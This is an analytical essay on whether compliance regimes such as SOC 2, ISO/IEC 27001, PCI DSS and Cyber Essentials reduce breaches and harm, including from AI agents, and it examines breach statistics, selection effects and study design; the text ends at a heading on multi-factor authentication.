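# Does Compliance-Driven Governance of AI Agents Reduce Harm?

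## What compliance consists of, and the claim being tested

Compliance is the practice of meeting a published set of requirements and proving it to outsiders. A company that complies with a security standard puts safeguards in place, keeps records of them, and lets an auditor or other assessor examine the records. Companies have done this for their computer systems for decades and now do it for AI agents, which are systems that use an AI model to take actions through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Standards written for agents are also appearing. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported one that the main American accountants' institute backs.

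The causal claim being tested is that a company that governs its AI agents through compliance does less harm than it would have done without compliance. A lower accident rate among certified companies would not establish this, since careful companies may be more likely to seek certification.

### A refund agent

A company might use an AI agent to handle customer service for several online shops. The agent answers shoppers' messages, reads their account records and issues refunds. When a shopper writes that a parcel never arrived, the agent finds the order in the shopper's account and calls a function in the payment software to refund the money. No employee reviews the case before the agent issues the refund.

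The company does not want to rely entirely on the model's judgment, so it installs controls, which are measures meant to prevent, detect or limit harm. One control makes the payment software reject any refund above $200 unless a supervisor has approved it. Another lets the agent open only the account of the shopper it is talking to. An instruction telling the agent to stay under $200 is much weaker than a check in the payment software, because a persistent shopper may talk the model out of following it.

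An audit artifact is any document or record that the company offers as proof that a control exists or works, such as the written refund policy or a screenshot of the $200 setting. The most detailed artifact is usually the audit log, a time-ordered record of events kept so that someone can later establish who or what did what. The glossary in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) also requires that an outsider be able to verify the log independently and use it to reconstruct a transaction from start to finish. For the refund agent, a log entry might hold the time, the account, the amount and the name of any supervisor who approved the refund. When an auditor or one of the shops asks for proof, the company sends an evidence export, a package containing three months of log entries, the policy and the screenshot.

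### From a written requirement to less harm

Between a standard and a reduction in harm lie five links, and each can break in its own way.

1. A standards body writes a requirement. The requirement can miss the harm. The technical rules of a British scheme, set out in NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026), leave custom-built parts of web applications out of scope and do not require backups. A refund agent that the company wrote itself could fall largely outside those rules, although the cloud services and user accounts behind it would fall inside.
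2. The company installs a control. It may install a feeble version, or guard one route and forget another. The $200 limit might apply to card refunds while the agent can hand out store credit freely.
3. The control leaves evidence. The evidence may be incomplete or out of date. A screenshot from January is no guide to July if an engineer raised the limit for a summer sale and never lowered it again.
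4. An assessor turns the evidence into a certificate (a formal finding that the company meets a published standard) or into a report. The assessor may not look hard enough. KPMG's *Beyond compliance* (2025) advises buyers to check how the auditor tested, because inspecting records or re-performing a sample of transactions is generally more persuasive than watching staff or asking them questions. KPMG sells these audits and has an interest in making cheaper rivals look thin, but the ranking is sensible on its face: a manager's word that the limit works is worth less than a sample of refunds that the auditor has rechecked.
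5. Harm falls, or it does not. Everything up to this point can go well and the losses continue. A fraudster who reports forty lost parcels at $150 each takes $6,000 without ever touching the $200 limit.

A control such as a refund limit can block a refund directly. Evidence and certificates reduce harm only indirectly, when the prospect of an audit makes a company install or maintain a control it would otherwise have skipped, or when buyers use the certificate to avoid careless suppliers. So a study showing that refund limits prevent fraud would support the limits, but it would not show whether certification leads companies to adopt more of them. A company can also have the controls without a certificate. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, notes that some organizations follow its security standard for the good practice it contains, without applying for certification.

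### How the main schemes differ

SOC 2 is an auditor's report on a company that provides services to others. A licensed accountant examines the company under rules written by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) lists three parts in the fuller version of the report: the company's description of its system, management's written assertion that the description is accurate and the controls worked, and the auditor's opinion, with the tests and their results. Management's assertion and the auditor's opinion are both attestations, signed statements that stated controls are in place or worked. They offer the reader assurance, meaning justified confidence that the company's claims about its controls are true.

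In a SOC 2 report, the company partly sets the standard it is judged by. The auditor uses AICPA criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy to judge whether the controls gave reasonable assurance that the company kept its service commitments. If the company has promised the shops nothing about wrongful refunds, a clean opinion may tell them very little about wrongful refunds. Because companies make different commitments, two reports may have little in common. A speaker in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* objected to SOC "badges" because a badge implies that everyone who displays it has done the same things.

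SOC 2 reports come in two types. Type I covers the design of the controls on a single date. Type II also covers operating effectiveness, which is whether the controls worked as intended throughout a period. *SOC 2 Reports*, by the accounting firm PBMares, gives the usual period as six to twelve months and suggests Type I for start-ups that need to close a deal quickly. Suppose the refund company switches off its $200 limit every December to cope with the holiday rush. A Type I report dated March 1 could be accurate without revealing the problem. A Type II report for the whole year should reveal it if the auditor's sample includes December. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026), the AICPA is revising the criteria behind both types and accepting comments until January 15, 2027.

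An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers a management system, the routine by which an organization finds and treats risks to its information. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022* lists obligations that include setting the system's boundaries, assessing risks, choosing controls to treat them, auditing the system internally and having top management review it at planned intervals. The official abstract from IEC (2022), the standard's co-publisher, says the requirements are generic, apply to organizations of any size or type, and cannot be skipped if they are in the standard's core clauses. *Guardians of Trust* (2023) describes a two-stage assessment in which the assessor reviews documents, then visits to check that the system operates. Since the company chooses its controls based on its own risk assessment, the certificate is evidence of the routine more than of any particular safeguard. A company that missed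 the refund agent in its risk assessment could run its management system well and still have no controls on that agent.

PCI DSS, the payment card industry's data security standard, is more prescriptive. Its twelve principal requirements include protecting stored card data, restricting access by business need, and logging all access. The standard is intended for anyone who stores, processes or transmits card data or could affect its security, so it would probably cover a refund agent that can reach card numbers. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Quick Reference Guide* (2022) explains that, depending on the card brand's program, a company either undergoes a detailed assessment or completes a self-assessment questionnaire, and that it signs an attestation in both cases.

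The council that writes the standard leaves enforcement to the card brands and to the banks that process merchants' card payments. Park and Hastings (2025) point out in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* that a bank may hesitate to punish a merchant it could lose as a client. They cite Verizon figures showing that full compliance fell from 43.4% of organizations in 2020 to 32.4% in 2022 and 14.3% in 2023. They regard the last drop as temporary and attribute it to preparations for a new version of the standard. Even in 2022, before that drop, about two-thirds of organizations did not fully comply with rules that the industry calls a minimum.

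Cyber Essentials is the narrowest of the four. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) built it around five technical controls: firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, user access control and malware protection. For the basic certificate, a company answers a questionnaire, a board member or equivalent signs off the answers, and an assessor marks them. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent technical tests of whether the same controls work (NCSC, *Cyber Essentials*). Of the 61,430 certificates awarded in the year to June 2026, 15,185 were Plus (Muncaster, 2026, *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low*), so about three-quarters rest mainly on the company's own answers.

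### What counts as harm

Harm here means data breaches, wrongful or destructive actions, and losses to third parties. These categories overlap, and the schemes cover them unevenly. The PCI glossary defines a breach as an intrusion in which someone may have disclosed, stolen, altered or destroyed card data. ISO's examples are broader: criminals selling clients' login details, a staff member accidentally deleting a row in a file, and a database going offline because the backup was inadequate.

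An agent's own errors don't fit well into the first category. When the refund agent sends $180 to the wrong person, it has valid access and uses a function the company gave it, so nobody has broken in. A company could truthfully report no breaches in a year when its agent paid thousands of dollars to people who were owed nothing, or wiped order histories while trying to correct an address.

Losses to third parties need separate attention because the company may not bear them. The shop pays for a wrongful refund, but if the agent reveals a shopper's home address to a stranger, the shopper suffers the consequences. The company therefore has less reason to prevent the harm. Its incident count is also an unreliable measure of harm, because the company may never learn of losses to outsiders.

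### What companies want from a certificate

A company may comply to reduce harm, to settle who is responsible after harm occurs, or to win customers. People often treat success at one of these goals as success at the others.

Records and signatures largely determine who is responsible. If the refund agent pays a fraudster, the log can help establish whether a supervisor approved the payment, and the contract can settle whether the company or the shop bears the loss, but neither recovers the money by itself. Similarly, under PCI DSS, a shop that outsources its payment operations remains responsible for ensuring that the supplier protects the card data. This gives the shop a reason to check its supplier, but it can satisfy its lawyers with a signed attestation and check nothing further.

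The commercial aim is explicit. NCSC promotes Cyber Essentials as protection against common threats and as a way to qualify for contracts and build customers' trust. KPMG describes clients who use SOC reports to decide whether to start or continue doing business with a supplier. The commercial and security aims diverge when the buyer needs a document more than it needs security. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* warns that a cheap SOC 2 report may satisfy a contract and still leave clients at risk.

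The best evidence here on motives for certification comes from *Information security management in ICT and non-ICT sector companies* (Mirtsch, Blind and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 125 German companies with ISO/IEC 27001 certificates. Respondents rated each motive from 1 to 5. Preventing incidents ranked first overall at 4.09, followed closely by customer demand at 3.94 and legal certainty at 3.91. Among information and communication technology (ICT) companies, customer demand ranked first at 4.37, ahead of preventing incidents at 4.07. Among the other companies, customer demand scored only 3.29, and legal certainty was nearly as important as preventing incidents. The ICT companies are the closest match to the companies now selling AI agents, so customer demand is probably a strong motive for those sellers too.

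The same respondents believed that the standard worked. They rated increased employee awareness at 4.35 and reduced risk of incidents at 4.03, but lower internal costs from incidents at only 2.56 and lower insurance premiums at 1.84. I would not put much weight on the high scores, because they come from the people responsible for information security in companies that had already paid for the certificate. The low scores are not decisive either, because a company does not know what a prevented attack would have cost.

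### The case for compliance

A certificate can reduce harm even if the company sought it for commercial reasons. The shops may demand proof of a refund limit only to protect themselves, and the company may add the limit only to keep their business, but the limit will still block a $900 refund.

Much of the case for compliance rests on the value of a minimum set of controls. NCSC argues that most cyberattacks are basic, like a thief trying a front door to see whether it is unlocked. Muncaster cites a 500-response survey by the security vendor ESET in which phishing, unpatched software, weak passwords and poor monitoring caused most incidents at small and medium-sized British firms. If that is roughly right, a short list of routine controls could prevent a good deal of damage, and a company could apply it without a sophisticated theory of its risks. Buyers can also write a minimum into their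 contracts.

Compliance can also make companies do work they tend to put off. Mirtsch and colleagues class ISO/IEC 27001 as a "preventive innovation", a term they take from the sociologist Everett Rogers, whose examples include seat belts and vaccination. Such measures spread slowly because they cost money now and their benefit is that something bad does not happen later. Once an audit is scheduled, someone has to list the systems, find out which accounts the refund agent can open, and explain to management why nobody has reviewed its permissions since launch. The German companies mostly did not wait for a disaster before starting. "Response to a specific incident" was the lowest-rated motive in the survey, at 1.34.

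Buyers also have trouble judging which suppliers are careful. A shop choosing between two customer-service companies cannot inspect either one's payment software, and both will say that their agents are safe. Economists call this an information asymmetry, and it can drive careful suppliers out of a market, because buyers who cannot recognize care will not pay extra for it. A SOC 2 Type II report gives the shop an outside auditor's tests and their results, which is far more than a sales presentation offers. How much the shop learns depends on how hard the report is to get. If a supplier with no working refund limit can get the same clean report at the same price as a supplier that enforces one, the report does not help the shop choose between them.

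## Whether certified organizations suffer fewer breaches

Certified organizations report fewer breaches and file fewer insurance claims than uncertified ones, by more than 90% in some figures. It is harder to tell how much of that gap the certificates caused, and few researchers have tried to find out with suitable data.

### The figures in favor of certification

The best-known figures concern Cyber Essentials, and they have grown over time. NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022) described certified small and medium-sized firms as 60% less likely to need to make a cyber insurance claim. NCSC's next annual review, using claims from 2022, suggested 80% fewer claims. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) repeated that figure; it was published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs the scheme with NCSC. By October 2024 the figure was 92%, which Feryal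 Clark, then cyber security minister, cited in her speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* as proof that the scheme improves security.

The 80% figure compares certified organizations with uncertified ones that held the same insurance policy. This is better than a comparison with all British businesses, since the same policy presumably covers the same losses. The 92% figure comes from the provider of the free insurance bundled with certification, according to Anne W, NCSC's head of industry assurance, in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*. None of these statements gives the number of claims or policies, or mentions any adjustment for size, sector, past incidents or the kind of data an organization holds.

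The reported reduction in claims rose from 60% to 92%, although the controls hardly changed. Anne W writes that the basic set is still the one from the 2014 launch. The rise means that certified organizations went from making 40 claims for every 100 in an equally large comparison group to making 8. A fivefold improvement from the same five controls is hard to believe. A different comparison group, or a very small number of claims, would more easily explain the change.

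Claims are also an imperfect count of breaches, because an organization files one only if it notices the incident, remembers that it has cover and thinks the claim is worth the trouble. According to *Access to incident response included with Cyber Essentials* (2025), published by the scheme's operator, IASME, the free policy provides £25,000 of cover to organizations that have a turnover under £20 million, certify the whole organization and opt in. A figure drawn from this policy therefore leaves out most large employers, about 52% of which held a certificate in the year to June 2026, according to an estimate in CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026). The figure may also miss more breaches at certified firms than at uncertified ones. A certified firm gets its cover by opting in on a form, while an uncertified firm with the same cover has presumably bought it, and a firm that paid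 for insurance is more likely to remember to use it.

The government cannot check the 92% figure against its own records. In *Cybercrime*, a written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2025) said that the department knows which organizations hold certificates but has no data on whether they reported an incident in the past year. In the same answer, Narayan cited the 92% figure as grounds for confidence. In another ministerial answer, reprinted on Parallel Parliament, the government said it also does not hold the number of payouts under the bundled insurance policy, because the policy is a commercial arrangement between IASME and certificate holders.

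IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024) describes St James's Place, a wealth manager that requires its partner firms to hold Cyber Essentials Plus. The company reported a fall of around 80% in security incidents. Because the partner firms had to certify, the fall is unlikely to come from careful firms volunteering, which could explain the insurance figure. But IASME mentions no comparison group, and if the company imposed the rule after an unusually bad year, incidents would probably have fallen anyway.

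HITRUST, an American organization that writes its own security framework and issues certificates against it, publishes an even more flattering figure. Its *Trust Report 2026* (2026) states that 99.62% of certified environments, the sets of systems that its certificates cover, reported no breach in 2025. Over four years, an average of 0.56% a year reported a breach. HITRUST learns of breaches from customers, who must notify it under their contracts, from outside assessors, who ask about breaches at a one-year check for one type of certificate, and from its own monitoring of public sources.

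HITRUST compares this record with four surveys in which 40% to 47% of companies had suffered a breach, and infers that its kind of assurance materially reduces the risk. But the surveys cover whole companies, whereas HITRUST's figure would exclude a theft from an office network outside the certified environment. One of the four, a British government survey, also counts any "breach or attack". In a later edition, phishing attacks hit 38% of businesses, according to ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'*, and many phishing attacks do no damage.

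A fairer comparison would count reported breaches on both sides. Westland (2018), in *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches*, linked a list of major reported breaches to 3,398 companies on two American stock exchanges and found 213 over roughly a decade. That is about 0.6% per company per year, which is close to HITRUST's average even though these companies were not selected for their security. The years differ and Westland's list includes only major breaches, so the similar rates do not show that HITRUST's certificate is useless. But a rate below 1% is unremarkable when only reported breaches are counted.

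Sellers of certification also cite lists of breached organizations as evidence. PECB, which sells ISO/IEC 27001 certification, reviewed companies that had suffered large breaches in 2014 and 2015 and reported that none held the certificate at the time. HITRUST reports that none of the 50 largest American healthcare breaches of 2025 occurred in an environment it had certified.

The more common the certificates were, the more surprising these zeros are. PECB's figures imply only about 24,000 certified companies worldwide at the end of 2014. Suppose that 2% of the companies big enough to make such a list held a certificate, and that holding one had no effect on the risk of a breach. A list of 20 victims would then include no certificate holders about 67% of the time, and a list of 50 would include none about 36% of the time. Neither PECB nor HITRUST gives the share of comparable companies that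 held its certificate, so readers cannot tell whether zero is lower than expected by chance.

### How selection alone can produce a gap

Suppose that careful firms suffer breaches at a rate of 2% a year and careless firms at 10%. Careful firms are keener on certificates, so 80% of certified firms are careful, against 20% of the others. The certificate itself does nothing. With 1,000 firms in each group, a year looks like this:

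| Group | Careful firms | Careless firms | Total breaches | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 800, with 16 breaches | 200, with 20 breaches | 36 | 3.6% |
| Uncertified | 200, with 4 breaches | 800, with 80 breaches | 84 | 8.4% |

In this example, certified firms suffer 57% fewer breaches. The whole difference is a selection effect, because careful firms are more likely to get certified and certification itself doesn't change a firm's breach rate. An insurer could sensibly charge certified firms less. But a government that attributed the difference to certification and required it of every firm would not reduce breaches, because a careless firm with a certificate still has a 10% breach rate.

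In this example, selection alone could produce a gap of at most 80%, which would occur if every certified firm were careful and every other firm careless. For selection to explain a 92% gap, breach rates would have to differ more between careful and careless firms, or some other distortion would have to contribute, such as uncertified policyholders being more willing to file claims.

A mixture of selection and real benefit seems more likely. If the certificate halved the breach rate of the firms that held it, and the sorting stayed at 80% and 20%, the certified rate would be 1.8% and the gap 79%. The insurance figures therefore cannot distinguish a useless certificate with perfect sorting from one that halves breaches with imperfect sorting, since both produce a gap of about 80%. Adjusting for size and sector would help only as far as they track carefulness, and two accountancy firms with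 30 staff each can differ widely in how quickly they install security updates.

There are signs in Britain that organizations already inclined toward security are more likely to certify. For DSIT's evaluation, the research firm Pye Tait surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organizations that had never held one. The holders thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place without certifying. DSIT acknowledges that such organizations may be more predisposed to security, though it also suspects some overconfidence. The holders rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among the others. CyberSmart uses application data to class about 71% of recent certificates as voluntary, and selection should be strongest among those.

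DSIT's impact evaluation did not measure whether certified organizations suffered fewer successful attacks. DSIT explains that attacks may be infrequent and that organizations may be reluctant to disclose them. The evaluators considered surveying organizations before certification and again at least a year later, but instead compared certified organizations with ones that had never certified, partly because it was quicker. The results are mostly opinions. For instance, 82% of certificate holders were confident that the controls protect against common threats. The uncertified organizations were about as confident in their own security, so confidence is poor evidence that either group was safe.

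One survey question came close to measuring an outcome. Clark told the anniversary event that organizations requiring certification of their suppliers "experience fewer third party cyber incidents". In the evaluation DSIT published the same day, 8% of scheme users said they had noticed fewer incidents since using Cyber Essentials to manage supplier risk, while 57% found it too difficult to judge.

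Selection can also make certified organizations look worse. The British government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey*, which follows the same organizations over time, found that those that had suffered an incident with a tangible impact were more likely to show better adherence to all five Cyber Essentials controls when next surveyed. ISMS.online's *Closing the resilience gap*, a vendor's article on the survey, adds that these organizations were also more likely to gain ISO/IEC 27001 or Cyber Essentials certification afterwards. The German certificate holders, by contrast, rated a specific incident as their weakest motive, though companies may not like to admit to it. If damage often comes first, a researcher who asks certified organizations whether they have ever had a breach will count some of the breaches that led them to certify.

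### Judging compliance after the breach

The payment card industry makes the stronger-sounding claim that no company that suffered a breach was fully compliant with PCI DSS at the time. Taken at face value, a long unbroken run of such cases would be hard to attribute to chance, even though full compliance is uncommon. At the 32.4% compliance rate that Park and Hastings give for 2022, ten victims picked without regard to compliance would all be non-compliant only about 2% of the time. At the 14.3% rate for 2023, this would happen about 21% of the time.

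The weakness is that investigators make the finding of non-compliance after a breach, when they know an attacker got in and are looking for how. Before the breach, the company has an assessment or a questionnaire that it filled in itself. PCI DSS is broad enough that whatever the investigators find will usually count as a violation. If the thief used an account with excessive permissions, the company had failed to restrict access by business need, and if nobody can reconstruct what the thief did, it had also failed to log all access. A breach that might have shown the standard failing to protect a compliant company is therefore counted as a breach of a non-compliant one.

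Suppose that compliance prevents no breaches and that 95% of merchants have at least one lapse that a determined investigator would find. Investigators would then find lapses at about 95% of the merchants that suffered a breach. This would look like strong support for the standard because nobody investigates the other merchants, where lapses would be just as common.

To refute the claim, an investigator would have to show that a company had met every part of all twelve requirements when it lost its customers' card numbers. That makes the claim nearly unfalsifiable. PECB makes a similarly hard-to-refute claim when it writes that the companies on its list either had no ISO/IEC 27001 management system or "were not implementing it properly".

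A fair test would fix each company's status in advance. Researchers would list which companies held a valid attestation on January 1 and which did not, then count the breaches in both groups through December. They would still have to deal with selection, but they could no longer reclassify a company because of the outcome. Customers also need to know a company's status in advance. A shop choosing a supplier in January can see only the attestation, and it doesn't help the shop to learn in June, after a breach, that the supplier had not really been compliant.

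### Studies with better comparisons

Some of the best evidence comes from American hospitals, partly because healthcare companies must report breaches of patient data to the federal government. *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) studied "meaningful-use attestation", in which a hospital declares that it has met a set of standards for electronic health records. The scheme aimed to spread the use of electronic records and to focus hospitals on protecting the data in them.

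Kwon and Johnson used propensity score matching to pair hospitals that attested with similar ones that did not, based on how likely each hospital was to attest given its observable characteristics. They then used difference-in-differences to compare the change in breaches in the two groups. For example, if breaches per 100 hospitals fell from 6 to 4 among attesting hospitals and from 5 to 4.5 among their matches, the estimated effect of attestation would be a reduction of 1.5 breaches per 100 hospitals (2 minus 0.5).

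This calculation removes any constant difference between the groups, including in carefulness, which makes it a large improvement on the insurance figures. But it cannot remove the effect of other changes made at the same time as attestation. For example, a hospital might hire a capable security chief who pushes through both the attestation and better defenses. The calculation would then attribute the effect of those defenses to the attestation.

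The results depended on the type of breach and the time since attestation:

- Attesting hospitals had fewer external breaches in the short term, but no continued improvement in the following year.
- Accidental internal breaches rose at first and fell in the long term.
- Kwon and Johnson found no link between attestation and malicious internal breaches.

Accidental breaches may have risen at first because staff made more mistakes with unfamiliar record systems. Or hospitals may have begun to notice mistakes they had been making all along, which would be an improvement despite the higher count. In either case, a researcher who stopped after one year would have drawn the wrong conclusion about accidents, and perhaps too optimistic a conclusion about outside attacks.

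Accidental internal breaches are probably the closest match to an AI agent's errors. An agent that refunds the wrong shopper is much like a clerk who sends a file to the wrong patient. I would be cautious with this comparison, because hospital staff may have improved through practice and training in ways an agent would not.

An earlier study by the same researchers, *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), suggests that compliance helps some organizations much more than others. They used data from 243 hospitals. Because compliance may reduce breaches while breaches also change compliance, they estimated both effects together using simultaneous equations. They compared hospitals by operational maturity, roughly how well developed their security operations already were.

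Compliance significantly improved actual security in the immature hospitals but had no effect in the mature ones, although breaches did hurt compliance there. Kwon and Johnson conclude that mature organizations are more likely to act out of concern for security itself, and immature ones out of concern for compliance. However, the study measured perceived compliance, and a hospital may overestimate how compliant it is.

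If the pattern holds elsewhere, the organizations that find an audit easiest are presumably those that gain least from it, because their security is already mature. A customer or regulator who requires disorganized suppliers to get certified may therefore prevent more harm per certificate than a voluntary scheme that attracts firms with good security. This would also help explain how a study could find little average benefit even if some organizations benefited a good deal.

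To test whether audit results predict breaches, Westland combined 58,937 reports on companies' internal controls with the breach data for 2005 to 2015. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed American companies to produce these reports. Section 302 covers management's own assessment, while section 404 covers the company's review of its controls over financial reporting, which outside auditors supervise.

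His model projects about 8.5% more breaches after a negative section 404 attestation, and 2.88% fewer when the controls covered by section 302 are effective. If these are relative changes, a 2% yearly breach rate would rise to about 2.17% in the first case and fall to about 1.94% in the second. The outside audit was roughly three times as informative as management's report, which favors paying for an outside opinion. Both effects are much smaller than a 92% reduction in claims.

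The audits were poor at identifying the weaknesses behind hacking and malware, which accounted for 106 of the 388 breaches on Westland's full list, more than any other category. This is not very surprising, since the auditors were examining financial reporting. They did better with payment card fraud, where every case had an adverse opinion, but the full list contained only 12 such cases.

Where a company had lost a laptop or other portable device, auditors had judged the controls effective 88% of the time. Westland suggests that employees were using portable devices to get around strict controls. The high percentage could also reflect how rarely auditors judge controls ineffective at any company. They issued such adverse opinions in 10.3% of cases in 2005 and only around 2% by 2009, so the 12% rate in the portable-device cases is, if anything, higher than usual.

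Westland's data also omit unreported breaches, and no model can recover them. He cites industry estimates that only 3% to 30% of breaches become public. If companies with weak controls are also less likely to notice or disclose breaches, the link between bad audits and breaches could be stronger than he found.

### SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001

There appears to be no study, including from 2025 and 2026, of whether organizations with a SOC 2 report or ISO/IEC 27001 certificate suffer fewer breaches. Existing research covers who obtains the report or certificate, what it costs and how others react to it.

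Schoenfeld, in *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits*, summarizes one of the first large studies of SOC reports. About 29% of companies in the S&P 500 had SOC audits, and companies that manage more data for corporate customers were more likely to have them. The audits were associated with an extra $900,000 a year in audit-related fees, or about 3,000 hours of work at $300 an hour. The summary reports no breach outcomes. Schoenfeld treats the fee as a lower bound on the audit's benefits, assuming that managers buy an audit only when it is worth more than it costs. That is reasonable, but the benefit to the company could consist entirely of contracts won rather than fewer breaches.

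Schoenfeld's findings also suggest why a breach study would be difficult. Companies that hold a lot of other companies' data are attractive targets, so a simple comparison might find more breaches among audited companies even if the audits reduced breaches. The reports are also hard to gather, because the American securities regulator doesn't collect them and Schoenfeld had to do so by hand.

A researcher who had the reports would find little variation in their conclusions. HITRUST's *The Assurance Gap* examined 103 SOC 2 reports from 37 audit firms, and every one had a clean opinion. Four in ten still listed at least one exception, which is a deviation the auditor found in testing but did not consider serious enough to change the opinion. HITRUST sells a rival certificate, and its sample may not be typical. But if clean opinions are even close to that common, a study would have to compare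 the reports' exceptions and scope, because the opinions would not distinguish strong companies from weak ones.

In the newest large study of ISO/IEC 27001, Mirtsch, Pohlisch and Blind (2025) analyzed the standard's adoption in 128 countries from 2006 to 2017 and concluded that organizations may use the certificate as a signal to others, especially where regulation is less strict. Other researchers have measured how share prices react when a company announces certification, but those reactions could reflect expected sales as easily as expected security.

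In the DSIT evaluation, 42% of the 53 organizations that held ISO/IEC 27001 but not Cyber Essentials said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. They may have had good reasons, since ISO/IEC 27001 lets a company choose controls to suit its own risks. But this small sample gives buyers some reason to doubt that a company with ISO/IEC 27001 has all the basic controls in Cyber Essentials.

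### Why the evidence is scarce

Serious breaches are rare enough in any one organization that a study needs a very large sample. Suppose that 2% of uncertified organizations suffer a breach each year and that certification truly cuts this by 30%, to 1.4%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none (5% significance). The number of organizations needed in each group is approximately

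n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two breach rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for 5% significance and 80% power. With rates of 0.02 and 0.014, n is about 7,300. The study would need some 14,600 organizations and would observe about 146 breaches in one group and 102 in the other. By comparison, 243 hospitals with a 2% breach rate would suffer about five breaches in a year.

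Smaller effects require far larger samples. A study would need about 110,000 organizations in each group to detect an 8.5% relative increase, the size of Westland's estimate for a negative section 404 attestation. A five-year study would need only about 1,500 in each group to detect the original 30% cut, provided that risks held steady and the organizations stayed in the study and kept the same certification status.

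Under-reporting further increases the required sample size. If only 30% of breaches become public, the top of the range Westland cites, the observed breach rates fall to 0.6% and 0.42%, and a study needs about 24,600 organizations in each group.

Uneven reporting is a worse problem because a larger sample does not correct it. If certification cut the true breach rate from 2% to 1.4%, but its logging and review requirements raised the share of breaches that become known from 50% to 75%, the recorded rates would be 1.0% for uncertified organizations and 1.05% for certified ones. The 30% reduction in breaches would look like a slight increase, and a larger sample would only make researchers more confident in that wrong conclusion.

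Random assignment would solve the selection problem. IASME's funded program helped 311 small and vulnerable organizations obtain Cyber Essentials Plus for free, and a future program could choose participants by lottery from eligible applicants. But at a 2% annual breach rate, 311 organizations would suffer only about six breaches a year, so a trial would need many times more organizations or a more common outcome than breaches.

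Britain has enough certified organizations for a large study without random assignment. Narayan counted 54,678 live certificates in October 2025, and the government knows who holds them but lacks a matching record of incidents. If it obtained one from insurers or the organizations themselves, researchers could compare certified organizations, before and after certification, with similar uncertified ones, much as Kwon and Johnson did with hospitals.

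## Why the same control protects one organization and not another

A control that prevents most losses at one firm may do little at another. Researchers know more about how controls affect losses than about how certificates affect them, largely because insurers can match what a firm said about its controls with the insurance claims it filed.

### Which controls go with fewer losses

Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, reviewed 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven from universities. They found the academic studies mainly through earlier reviews, searched the white papers of insurers and brokers, and asked a few practitioners for more. They included a study if it used data from real systems facing real attackers and linked security measures to an outcome that matters to a whole organization, such as an insurance claim. The studies' measures differed too much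 to average the 128 extracted results, so Woods and Seymour looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top.

Requiring evidence from real attacks rules out some favorable results. In one exercise, researchers drew 200 known software flaws at random and found that 137 of them would affect four imaginary companies. The Cyber Essentials controls at least partly dealt with 98.5% of those 137. But the exercise assumed that the companies installed security updates promptly, which many real companies don't, and real attackers don't choose flaws at random.

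Reducing the attack surface, the parts of a system that an attacker can reach, ranked first. Firms do this through hardening, which means closing unused network ports, switching off risky services and enforcing safe settings. Patching speed ranked second. One insurer found that policyholders with a single unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to file a claim, and those running software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely.

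Part of an organization's attack surface comes from its size. In a study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network, and dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. So a large company with good controls can easily have more incidents than a small, careless one.

Both of the top-ranked controls require continuing work. Woods and Seymour conclude that how a firm implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control. They also warn that researchers study what is easy to measure, often by scanning a firm's internet-facing systems from outside. Such a scan would not detect a refund agent's $200 limit, so we can't use the ranking to judge how useful a limit like that is.

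### What the insurance figures measure

The most-quoted numbers come from Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023). Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker, combined clients' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of American claims and notices of possible claims, ending in November 2021. For each yes-or-no question it calculated a "signal strength":

signal strength = share of "no" firms with an event ÷ share of "yes" firms with an event

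A value of 2 means firms without the control had events twice as often as firms with it. Hardening scored 5.58, compared with 2.92 for privileged access management. The hardening question was whether a firm's software enforces its chosen settings and reapplies them. The refund company's equivalent would be a program that restores the $200 limit whenever someone changes it. The question on privileged access management was whether the firm uses a dedicated tool to manage administrator rights on its computers.

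The 5.58 ratio for hardening depends on a small and unusual comparison group, because 96% of firms answered yes. Given the overall event rate of 9.6%, the ratio implies that about 8% of the "yes" firms had an event, against about 45% of the "no" firms. A firm without such a common control is probably behind in many other ways too. Marsh McLennan looked at each control in isolation, so the ratio also includes the effect of everything else those firms neglected.

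The patching questions have the same problem. A target of fixing critical flaws within seven days scored 1.57, but the same target for less serious "high severity" flaws scored 2.19. Fixing the less serious flaws can hardly prevent more attacks than fixing the critical ones. More likely, the 24% of firms that aim to fix even those within a week are unusually well run. Firms also reported their targets, which they may not meet.

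### The puzzle of multi-factor authentication

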